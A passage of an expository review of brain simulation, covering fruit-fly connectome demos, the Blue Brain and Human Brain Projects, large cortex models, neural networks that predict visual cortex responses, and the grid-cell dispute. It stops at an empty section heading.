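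In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at how these demonstrations worked. Most of those whose source he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it was overtrained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connections themselves by backpropagation. Mineault found such projects fun but wrote that in them "the connectome is beside the point".

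The blackjack game *FlyJack* is unusually open about this. It encodes the cards as smells, so the player's total and the dealer's card set how fast different smell neurons fire. It then replays stored simulations of the brain's response. The only trained part is a linear readout, a weighted sum of neural activity that determines whether to take another card. The fly's gestures are scripted animations. Like the sphinx's trained network, the readout would probably work with any network that responded differently to different hands.

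*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that drives a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors feed back into the neurons for balance and leg position, whereas the Doom and Mario projects have no such feedback. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes a developer's failed attempt to teach the connectome Pong and suggests that a fly's brain may be incapable of learning the game. Nobody knows how well a living fly would play Pong or Beat Saber, so the failure at Pong is as hard to interpret as the success at Beat Saber.

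### Telling a working brain model from an animation

A reviewer of the sphinx asked how its builders would have discovered that it was useless if they had not designed it to be. An obvious check is to replace the brain model with the three rules or with a scrambled connectome. If the behaviour stays the same, that behaviour is not evidence for the original wiring.

The way a connectome is scrambled can bias the comparison, however. Gyujeong Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, let simulated foragers evolve for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and some with scrambled versions of it. The real wiring sends 0.012 percent of its smell signals straight to the neurons that command movement. Two standard ways of scrambling it raised this to more than 10 percent, which gave the scrambled brains a shortcut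 from smell to movement. The real wiring did no better than the scrambled versions on the main measure, and it was behind both at the final test. This comparison may therefore have favoured the scrambled versions, whereas the usual bias favours the real wiring.

Perturbations are a better test, because a script has no neurons to switch on or off. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* reports that Gizem Özdil and colleagues used a connectome-based model of grooming to identify ten types of neuron that probably coordinate the movements. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would stop grooming, and real flies stopped almost immediately when the researchers activated it. The three rules could not have predicted this result, though it is much less striking to watch than Eon's video.

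The Carboncopies Foundation also wants modellers to compare activity inside the model with recordings from living flies. The fly's internal compass would be a good place to start. Activity moves around this ring of neurons as the fly turns, so activity in a virtual fly's ring should move in the same way when its body turns. Shiu and colleagues cite a similar integrate-and-fire model that accurately reproduced the ring's behaviour, so this test is feasible.

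A virtual fly should also respond differently to the same stimulus in different circumstances. A real fly loses interest in sugar once it has eaten enough, but Eon's fly would presumably keep eating. Modellers could also offer dust and sugar at the same time, so that the virtual fly has more than one sensible action, and compare its choice with a real fly's.

Replacing the trained controllers with the fly's own nerve cord would make walking a meaningful test. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes this approach with a connectome of both the brain and the nerve cord. Brunton and colleagues caution that researchers still have to work out which of the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in these maps connect to which sensors and muscles.

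A model would have to pass an even harder test to be called an "upload". The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether the model carries the memories of an individual animal. An experimenter could teach a fly to avoid a particular smell, map its brain, and see whether the model avoids that smell while a model of an untrained fly does not. This would work only if the map captured what the fly learned, which is doubtful while fly maps lack synapse strengths.

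## Detailed simulations of rodent cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, simulated mammalian cortex and modelled each neuron in as much biological detail as it could. The fly modellers had used the same simple equation for every neuron, but they had an accurate wiring diagram. Blue Brain had to infer the wiring because nobody had mapped a large enough piece of cortex.

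This is bottom-up modelling, in which the modeller describes the parts accurately, connects them and observes what the whole does, without needing to know what problem the tissue solves, the question Marr wanted answered first. According to Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains*, Markram's early aim was to simulate a single unit of cortex from a two-week-old rat on an IBM Blue Gene computer that cost $2 million a rack. In a 2009 TED talk he went further, forecasting a simulated human brain within ten years and promising the audience "a hologram to talk to you", as Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* reported ten years later.

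### Building a block of cortex from samples

The project's main result appeared after a decade. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a simulated block of 0.29 cubic millimetres from the region of rat cortex that handles touch on the hind legs. The block contains about 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections and 37 million synapses.

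To learn which cells belong in the block, the researchers recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue and stained them to show their branches. About 2,000 stains were clear enough to classify, and the researchers traced 1,009 of these cells in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types by shape, and 207 when they also counted firing pattern. Software then repaired the branches that slicing had cut off, and made varied copies of the traced cells by slightly changing the angles and lengths of their branches.

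Each neuron is a compartmental model with up to 13 kinds of ion channel. Nobody had measured how densely each kind covers each part of each cell, so a program searched for densities that reproduced recorded features such as the height and frequency of spikes. The researchers tested the resulting models on input currents not used for fitting and kept the roughly 40 percent that behaved like real cells.

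The researchers inferred the wiring from the cells' shapes. After positioning every cell in the block, the program found 638 million places where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. Real axons form synapses at far fewer such places, so the program removed about 94 percent of them. It deleted some at random, then deleted connections with very few contacts, because two connected neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. In the finished block, a connected pair of neurons shares 4.5 synapses on average.

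Synapse strengths were the weakest part of the data. The 55 shapes form 1,941 plausible kinds of connection, and Markram and colleagues calibrated the strengths for nine of them. The published strengths made the model's responses too small, so the researchers raised the excitatory strengths about threefold and the inhibitory ones about twofold, arguing that the original experiments had underestimated them. They gave all the other kinds average strengths for broad classes, such as excitatory neurons acting on inhibitory ones. When they checked these averages against ten more kinds, the correlation between the model's responses and the real ones was 0.6, so the model accounted for about a third of the variation.

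### What the block reproduced

The researchers estimate that only 20 percent of the synapses on the block's neurons come from other neurons in the block. The rest come from other parts of the brain, which the model does not include. To make up for this missing input, the researchers injected a steady current into every cell.

The simulated tissue then produced bursts of activity about once a second, as real slices of cortex do. The researchers next lowered the calcium in the simulated fluid around the cells from 2 millimolar, the usual level in slice experiments, to 1 millimolar, a level typical of a living brain, and the bursts gave way to irregular firing. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release their chemical signal, and excitatory synapses in the model were more sensitive to it than inhibitory ones. The researchers then made the same change to real slices and saw the same switch.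 This successful perturbation test is the paper's best evidence, although it only shows that the model got the direction of a large change right.

They also compared the model with published findings about cortical activity, mostly from living animals, without adjusting it to fit any of them.

| Finding | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Different cell types respond differently when something moves one whisker, and inhibitory cells tend to respond first | Similar, but fewer cells reduced their firing |
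| Excitation and inhibition rise and fall together and largely cancel | Reproduced |
| Groups of three neurons fire in precisely timed, repeating sequences | Reproduced, but only near one calcium level |
| Some neurons fire along with the whole population ("choristers") and others do not ("soloists") | Reproduced, with somewhat too many choristers |

The paper describes these results as achieved "without parameter tuning". The researchers did not tune the cells and synapses during these comparisons, but they did choose the state of the circuit. They ran every comparison at about 1.25 millimolar calcium, near the transition between synchronous bursts and irregular firing. The paper gives 0.9 to 1.1 as the usual range in living animals, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as they fall asleep. In the simulations, the repeating sequences disappeared at 1.0.

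The matches also do not show that the detail was necessary. Theorists had already used much simpler networks to explain how excitation and inhibition cancel, and Markram and colleagues cite their work. The researchers could have tested what the compartments and the 207 cell types contribute by simplifying the block and repeating the comparisons, but the paper reports no such test.

Other predictions remained untested in tissue. In the simulation, silencing the upper layers of the cortex made the block more synchronous, while silencing the deeper layers made it less so. Experimenters could check this with optogenetics. The model also omits gap junctions, glia and neuromodulation, and it cannot learn because it has no plasticity. It received simple pulses through simulated fibres from the thalamus, the relay station for most of the senses, but performed no task with them. It therefore offers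 no evidence about what this patch of cortex computes.

### The Human Brain Project and its critics

By the time this paper appeared, Markram had persuaded the European Commission to support a much larger plan. The Human Brain Project started in October 2013 with the headline goal of simulating a human brain and an announced budget of a billion euros over ten years. About half was to come from the Commission, and most of the rest from the national funding bodies of member states.

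Neuroscientists protested within a year. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), dated 7 July, criticized the project's "overly narrow approach", poor governance and lack of openness. The project's latest plan had removed a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. The signatories called for a transparent review or, if the Commission could not secure one, for the money to go to grants for individual researchers. They pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding if the Commission refused. More than 750 people eventually signed, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months after the letter.

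The letter was mainly about management and the balance of the research, but individual signatories also attacked the scientific plan. Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called the goal of a larger-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature". Zach Mainen of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Portugal told Scientific American that the project had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function".

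Eve Marder, whose group had found that very different circuits can produce the same stomach rhythm, gave a reason to agree with Mainen. In her 2015 essay *Understanding Brains*, she argued that neuroscientists have to balance respect for biological detail against the ability to see past it to general principles, and that intuition may matter more as data accumulate. Degeneracy makes this a practical problem for anyone who models a circuit before knowing how it works. If nearly all the connection strengths in a simulated block are averages, the block can produce a realistic rhythm for the wrong reasons, and modelers can't detect the mistake from the rhythm alone.

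Critics gained another argument as artificial intelligence began to recognise images and speech without imitating neurons in any detail. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, told IEEE Spectrum in February 2015 that "Our models do not aspire to be models of the brain", in a passage reproduced in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. Many components of his systems came from theory, intuition or trial and error instead of neuroscience, and he disliked the claim that deep learning works "just like the brain" because it led to hype. LeCun still thought the brain had something to teach engineers. In another extract, in *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems* (2015), he says that artificial systems lack "some very basic principles of biological learning".

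If LeCun is right about what is missing, adding ion channels to a model will not supply it. Finding principles of learning requires a model that learns, and the synapses in Markram's block never change with experience. This is an objection to detailed simulation as a route to intelligent machines. It is a weaker objection to using detailed simulation to study tissue, which was the purpose of the 2015 paper.

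### Markram's defence

Markram called the criticisms "premature" and compared them to the early hostility towards the Human Genome Project, according to BBC's *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*. The project's formal reply, in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, said its members were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion.

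The comparison with the genome project is weak. Genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like and could check each part by sequencing it again. Neuroscientists had not agreed on which details a finished brain model must contain or how to test it.

Markram and colleagues made a better case in their 2015 paper. They doubted that experiments alone could supply enough data, since their 207 cell types form 27,625 kinds of connection and nobody can record from all of them. They argued that biological measurements constrain one another, so a model can fill some of the gaps and expose errors in the data. For example, earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex. They found that this was too few to account for the number of synapses, so they counted again and got about 109,000.

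This is an achievement for the bottom-up method, and it did not depend on the simulation behaving like a brain. The method works best where two measurements have to agree, as the numbers of cells and synapses do. It is much less reliable for quantities that no other measurement constrains, such as the strength of one kind of synapse.

### How the projects ended

The Commission's reviewers shared some of the critics' concerns. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed up their message in 2015 as reform or die. According to an account reposted by Wenxuecity, the project's directors had already voted that February to replace its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with a larger board. The project then shifted from simulating a whole brain towards building shared research tools.

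The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project* gives its final budget as more than 600 million euros, shared by more than 500 researchers at more than 150 institutions in 19 countries. The project's closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, counts 3,137 publications. Its researchers produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, intended to help surgeons find where seizures start. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform that offers brain data, atlases, simulation software and access to computers with neuron-like circuits.

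*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, reviewed the whole project for the Commission. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* announced their findings under the headline that the project had "significantly advanced neuroscience". EBRAINS has an obvious interest in that verdict. Still, the project paid for a good deal of useful research, although it did not deliver the simulated human brain that had won it the money.

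The book *A Brain for Europe* (Mahfoud, 2026) examines why nobody built the unified model. Mahfoud spent time among the neuroscientists involved and connects their disputes to a political one. The Commission wanted a project that would unite European science, and arguments over whether Europe should value unity or diversity shaped the arguments over how to model a brain. This helps explain why a single model appealed to funders when many neuroscientists preferred several competing ones, but it does not settle whether the single model could have worked with better management. Lack of data would have been an obstacle under any management, since most of the synapse strengths in the 2015 paper were guesses, even though it modeled a block of tissue smaller than a grain of rice.

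### Larger models of rat and mouse cortex

Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. One of its last large models, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, covers eight neighbouring regions of rat cortex with 4.2 million compartmental neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It has about 140 times as many neurons as the 2015 block.

The newer model's builders handled missing input more carefully. They replaced the steady current with fluctuating input and allowed themselves only ten adjustable settings at the level of the whole network. Nine set the strength of the outside input to different groups of cells, and the tenth controls how much that input fluctuates. After fitting a synapse to recordings from pairs of cells, they did not change it to improve the network's behaviour. They recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which they had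 used for calibration. But to model a two-week-old rat, they had to borrow data from mice, adult animals and other parts of the cortex.

The same paper also tests how well wiring can be inferred from cell shapes. An electron microscope map of a piece of mouse cortex had shown that one type of inhibitory neuron preferentially forms synapses around the cell body of its targets, and another mainly inhibits other inhibitory neurons. When the researchers rewired the model to match these patterns, inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach realistic firing rates. Responses to a stimulus grew stronger in the upper layers and weaker in the deeper ones. Inferring the wiring from cell shapes alone had therefore missed targeting that changes how the circuit responds.

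The journal *eLife* judged the results solid, but its reviewers thought the team could probably have obtained them with a much smaller portion of the model.

The Allen Institute in Seattle tested more directly whether detail matters. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues published a model of about 230,000 neurons from the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. They built two versions with the same wiring, one with compartmental neurons in the centre of the patch and simpler cells around them, and the other with point neurons throughout. In both, they adjusted the connections until the activity resembled recordings from awake mice. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates.

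The compartments added little for that output, which suggests that modellers should build the simpler version first and add detail if it fails.

In November 2025 Arkhipov and a team led by Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira, of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model contains about 9 million compartmental neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so simulating a day would take about a month. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the cortex as in a resting state, meaning that the model was not processing visual or tactile input. The model averages about 2,900 synapses per neuron, roughly half the 5,900 that Markram and colleagues' estimates imply for rat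 cortex.

Arkhipov cautioned in GeekWire that being able to run a simulation of this size does not make it "complete or accurate". He presented the result as a test of technical feasibility, which is fair, and thought that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach. The run showed that software could divide millions of branching cells among a supercomputer's processors and still finish in a reasonable time, which had been in doubt. It did not establish whether the simulated activity resembles a mouse's.

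### Runs with as many neurons as a human brain

Simulations with simplified neurons reached as many neurons as a human brain much earlier. Eugene Izhikevich ran one in 2005 on 27 ordinary processors. His model had too many synapses to store, so the program generated the wiring again at every time step. IBM ran an even larger network in 2012 to prepare for a new kind of chip. A Japanese team that included Tadashi Yamazaki, who later worked on the Fugaku model, simulated a human-sized cerebellum. Fudan University's network used scans of a living person's brain to set the wiring between regions.

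| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Nearly 1,000 trillion | 50 days |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 26 minutes |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 10 minutes |
| Fudan University, 2023 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 2 minutes |

IBM's network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody considered it a superhuman mind. *Going from Neurons to Whole Brains*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, says that simulating a whole brain of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons is already possible, but that the result "doesn't really do much". Having the right number of neurons is no reason to expect a network to think if most of its connections are invented.

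### What a run can show when most settings are guesses

A simulation can still be informative if its conclusions do not depend on the guesses. Running many versions with different settings is one way to check this. Markram and colleagues built 42 versions of their block, using measurements from five animals and different random placements of the cells. All of them showed the transition between synchronous and irregular firing, at calcium levels between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar in the versions based on individual animals. The transition therefore does not depend on one animal's anatomy or one particular arrangement of cells. But every version used the same rules for synapse strength, so these simulations did not test whether the transition would survive if those rules were wrong.

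Testing the guesses takes far more runs. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated 20.25 million versions of a circuit with three cells. At the Fugaku model's speed, simulating one second of that many versions of the mouse cortex would take the supercomputer about 20 years, and those versions would barely sample the model's possible settings. This is the strongest practical argument for smaller and simpler models, because a team that can run its model a million times can find out which guesses matter and then ask experimenters to measure those.

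## Neural networks that predict the responses of visual cortex

Markram and his colleagues modelled the cortex from the bottom up, but other researchers work from the top down. They train an artificial neural network on recordings of brain activity or on a task that animals can do, such as recognising objects, and then check whether it responds to pictures as the brain does. Neuroscientists use the term "encoding model" for a model that predicts a neuron's response from the stimulus.

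Most of this research is on vision, because experimenters can control what an animal sees and engineers already have networks that recognise images well. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex, V1, where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. The signals then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, where some neurons respond to whole objects such as faces. An image-recognition network also has a sequence of layers, each computing its features from the layer before, so researchers can test which layer best matches each area.

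### From network features to a neuron's response

To compare a network with a neuron, researchers show both of them the same images. For each image x they record the activity of the units in one layer, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, and predict the neuron's response as a weighted sum:

ŷ(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + b

They choose the weights w on one set of images to make this quantity as small as possible:

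Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + α Σ wᵢ²

The left-hand sum is the prediction error. The right-hand sum penalises large weights, which stops the model from fitting noise when there are more weights than images. The researchers then freeze the weights and predict the responses to images they held back from the fit.

Even a perfect model would miss some of the variation, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image. The noise ceiling is the largest share of the variation that any model could explain. If the experimenter shows every image N times, then

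ceiling = (N × V − v) / ((N − 1) × V)

Here V is the variance of the averaged responses across images, and v is the variance across images within a single round of showings, averaged over the rounds. The score is the explained variance (the squared correlation r² between predictions and averaged responses) divided by the ceiling.

Suppose the fitted weights are 2 and 1, b is 1, and the neuron sees four new images twice each:

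| Image | z₁ | z₂ | Predicted response | First showing | Second showing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The averages have a variance of 5. The two rounds have variances of 8 and 4, so their mean, v, is 6, and the ceiling is (2 × 5 − 6) / (1 × 5), or 0.8. The predictions correlate with the averages at 0.8, so they explain 64 percent of the variance. Dividing 0.64 by the ceiling gives 0.8, so the model explains 80 percent of the variance that any model could explain.

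Many papers instead report a normalised correlation, which is r divided by the square root of the ceiling. In this example it is 0.89, which makes the same fit look better.

### Brain-Score and its successors

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues compared many networks with neural recordings from monkeys. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of IT neurons better. The best network explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, although they had not trained it on any neural data. Its last layer matched IT best and the layer before matched V4 best, so the order of the layers resembled the order of the visual areas.

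In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and others launched Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for this kind of comparison. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) describes a typical use, which is to average a network's scores for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour into one number.

Networks' scores for predicting brain responses have since levelled off. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets: electrode recordings from macaques, and brain scans and recordings from outside the skull in people. Scores rose as networks trained on more images, then flattened on every dataset. Increasing network size raised scores less than adding images did. Network designs whose scores differed sharply after little training reached similar scores after a lot of it.

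Training the networks on brain recordings as well raised the scores only slightly. One network's average normalised correlation rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its object recognition accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The largest gains came from the last step, the fitted map from features to responses, which improved steadily with more recordings. An ordinary linear map in these tests had 230 million weights on average, so a low score may mean that the map had too little data. Part of a high score comes from the map rather than the network. With linear maps, the scores in Gokce and colleagues' comparison ranged from 0.80 for one set of monkey recordings to about 0.25 for one set of electrical recordings from the human scalp.

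### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Other groups train their networks only on neural recordings, not on a task. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the largest such model of vision. The team used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice as they watched films. The mice's heads were fixed in place, but they could walk on a treadmill.

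The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what image reached the mouse's retina. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert the animal is. The core, by far the largest part, turns the film into 512 features at each point of the visual field. The readout gives each neuron a position in the visual field and its own 512 weights, and computes the neuron's response from a weighted sum of the features at that position.

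The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of film per mouse, the median normalised correlation passed 0.65 in all four. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to do as well. The model is much better than its predecessors, but a correlation of 0.65 means it explains about 42 percent of the variance that a perfect model could predict.

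The harder test used stimuli unlike the training films: still photographs, flashing dots, drifting striped patches, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. Earlier models trained on natural films had struggled with artificial stimuli. With 16 minutes of natural film, the model with the shared core reached a median score of more than 0.55 on the striped patches, while the single-mouse networks needed more than an hour to reach that level. Wang and colleagues also measured the angle each neuron preferred, in the living mouse and in the model. For the 11 percent of neurons with the sharpest preference, the two differed by a median of 4 degrees.

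This is a demanding form of the first test for every model in these cases, which is predicting new recordings. The model covers only excitatory neurons in animals that watched passively, and its recordings do not resolve single spikes. Pooling data across animals also works less consistently outside vision. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on electrode recordings from 139 mice, and no method did well at all three tasks of decoding behaviour, predicting activity and identifying the brain region.

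### Joining the twin to the wiring

A digital twin is a model fitted to recordings from one animal or piece of tissue so that researchers can experiment on it in software. It is especially useful after the animal has died. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then sliced the tissue and mapped it with electron microscopes. The map contains about 500 million synapses. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to this mouse so that they could continue to simulate its responses to films after its death.

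The model received no anatomical data, yet each neuron's 512 readout weights carried some information about the neuron's anatomy. From the weights alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. It also identified which of 11 cell types, distinguished by anatomists by shape, a neuron belonged to 32 percent of the time, against 9 percent by chance.

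Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the twin to study which neurons connect to which. People had proofread the axons of 148 neurons, which formed synapses on 4,811 neurons with known responses. For comparison, the researchers used neurons whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the same axons without forming a synapse. They measured how similarly two neurons respond by showing the twin 250 new ten-second clips, because the mouse had seen only six clips often enough to measure this directly. In other mice, the twin's estimates agreed better with a 30-clip measurement than a six-clip measurement did.

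Neurons that responded alike were more likely to connect, both within an area and between areas. Direct recordings from the mouse gave the same result, so it does not depend on the digital twin. The new finding came from the twin's readout, which separates the features a neuron responds to from the location of its receptive field. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. Once an axon and a dendrite were close together, similar features made a synapse more likely, but similar locations did not. Ding and colleagues suggest that a coarser process brings the axons and dendrites of similar neurons near each other, and that learning at individual synapses then selects for shared features.

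The effects are small. The correlation between the similarity of two neurons' responses and the size of the synapse between them is only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of a percent of the variation in synapse size. The data also come from one mouse, and *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which describes the MICrONS dataset, says the map still needs extensive proofreading.

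*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a stronger test of such a model. The researchers recorded neurons in living mice, trained a network to predict their responses, used it to create new images for individual neurons, and showed those images to the same neurons. They then applied the method to the MICrONS twin and found that neurons in the upper layers of V1 tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send them input. Vision scientists have long proposed that the cortex builds up tolerance this way, and this finding draws on wiring and responses measured in the same tissue.

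### Experiments that change one factor at a time

The best-known criticism of ranking networks by how well they predict brain responses came from psychologists. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argued that a network that predicts these responses well may process images in a completely different way from the brain, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works by a different mechanism.

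A network can predict a neuron's responses to natural photographs without detecting the same feature. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat and a network detects the texture of fur. In ordinary photographs cat shapes come with fur, so the network's features predict the neuron very well. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change shape while keeping texture the same, or the reverse. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues did this with images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for a standard network.

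Bowers and colleagues argue that Brain-Score discards this kind of information. One of its datasets systematically varies the size, position and orientation of objects, and another compares photographs with line drawings, but the final score averages over all the conditions. They say networks account for "almost no results from psychological research", and want modellers to test their networks against controlled experiments.

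*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with many replies, most of which accepted that the failures were real. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that can cover the whole range of human cognition without neglecting individual phenomena. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argued that a successful model has to explain both controlled experiments and observational data. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) went further than the critics by arguing that the mismatch with human vision gets worse as networks grow, and it proposed changing how networks learn. Geirhos's experiment gives some reason to think that would help. When his group trained the network on pictures with scrambled textures, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

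This is a good answer to the claim that networks can never see as people do. But a high score still doesn't show that a network shares a mechanism with the brain, because the network that relied on texture scored well too. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of classic psychological experiments for networks, has since made the tests Bowers and colleagues asked for easier to run. The mouse model also partly meets their demand for controlled tests. Its test stimuli were noise patterns that differed only in angle, and it got the preferred angles of most sharply tuned neurons nearly right.

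### Different networks with the same score

Networks that work differently often predict the brain's responses about equally well, so a high score does not identify the brain's method. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that networks trained to judge spatial properties of objects match the ventral stream about as well as networks trained to name objects. Neuroscientists had taken the earlier success of object-naming networks as a sign that the ventral stream exists to name objects, and this result weakens that argument.

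*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos. Several networks with different designs and training were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. With a fitted linear map, the top networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. By this measure, several incompatible networks had solved the problem.

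They therefore added a stricter test. Activity in one person's V1 closely resembles activity in another person's V1 and resembles activity in other areas to differing degrees. This pattern is much the same from person to person, so a network layer that models V1 should show it too. None of the networks matched the pattern as closely as another human brain did, and networks that had tied on the ordinary test differed on this one. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos and had the highest scores overall, failed for most areas. With a linear map, they predicted V1 and much later areas about equally well, so a good score for V1 was little evidence that they modeled V1 in particular.

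Supporters of task-trained networks reply with what the philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the fewer ways there are to do it, so networks and brains that both do it well should end up alike. On this view, the agreement among networks is evidence that they have found the same solution as the brain. Höfling and colleagues answer that networks and brains may agree only on general features of natural images, which are useful for almost any task, but use those features differently. Their pattern test supports this answer, because the convergence broke down when they looked beyond a single score. They conclude that a network can be a good tool for predicting the brain without being a model of it.

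### The grid-cell dispute

The same argument arose over grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that deals with position. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

In 2018 researchers trained neural networks to do path integration, which means tracking position from speed and direction alone. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns, although the networks had not been trained to produce them. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) was one of the first reports of this. The result seemed to explain why grid cells exist, since any system that learned path integration might develop them.

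In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks on path integration, using different settings. Nearly all learned the task, but only a small share developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended largely on how the modeller had encoded the correct answer during training. They appeared when the target was a set of artificial place cells (cells that fire at one location) with an unusual profile, a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression. Schaeffer and his colleagues said that real place cells lack this profile and that the spacing of the grid also followed from the modeller's settings. They concluded that the modellers had in effect built the grids in. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, by Li, Deng and Wang (2020), had already reported that grids required "a proper setting of training parameters", and that grid-like patterns appeared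 even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and their colleagues replied that their earlier mathematical theory had predicted exactly when grids should appear. The theory required a target with that kind of profile and other conditions, such as units whose activity cannot fall below zero. They argued that the new experiments, in which grids failed to appear without these conditions, confirmed the theory.

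The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both accept that path integration alone does not produce grids, contrary to the simplest version of the 2018 claim. Schaeffer's criticism is sound against that version. The reply is a sound defence of the theory, but it turns the conditions required for grids into claims about the animal, which need to be tested in animals. Schaeffer and Fiete also continued to use the method. In 2023 they reported networks that developed grids of several sizes without place-cell targets, after choosing the training objective on theoretical grounds.

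*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, finds that grids are the most efficient code for position that can also be updated from the animal's own movements. Without that requirement, cells that fire at several random places would be more efficient. This is an answer to Marr's question of what problem the tissue solves, and researchers reached it using both mathematics and neural networks.

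Models of movement are just as sensitive to the modeller's choices. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a network to reach anywhere with a simulated arm before training it on laboratory tasks. The pretraining made the network more like monkey motor cortex on two tasks and less like it on a third.

### Whether a prediction explains the tissue

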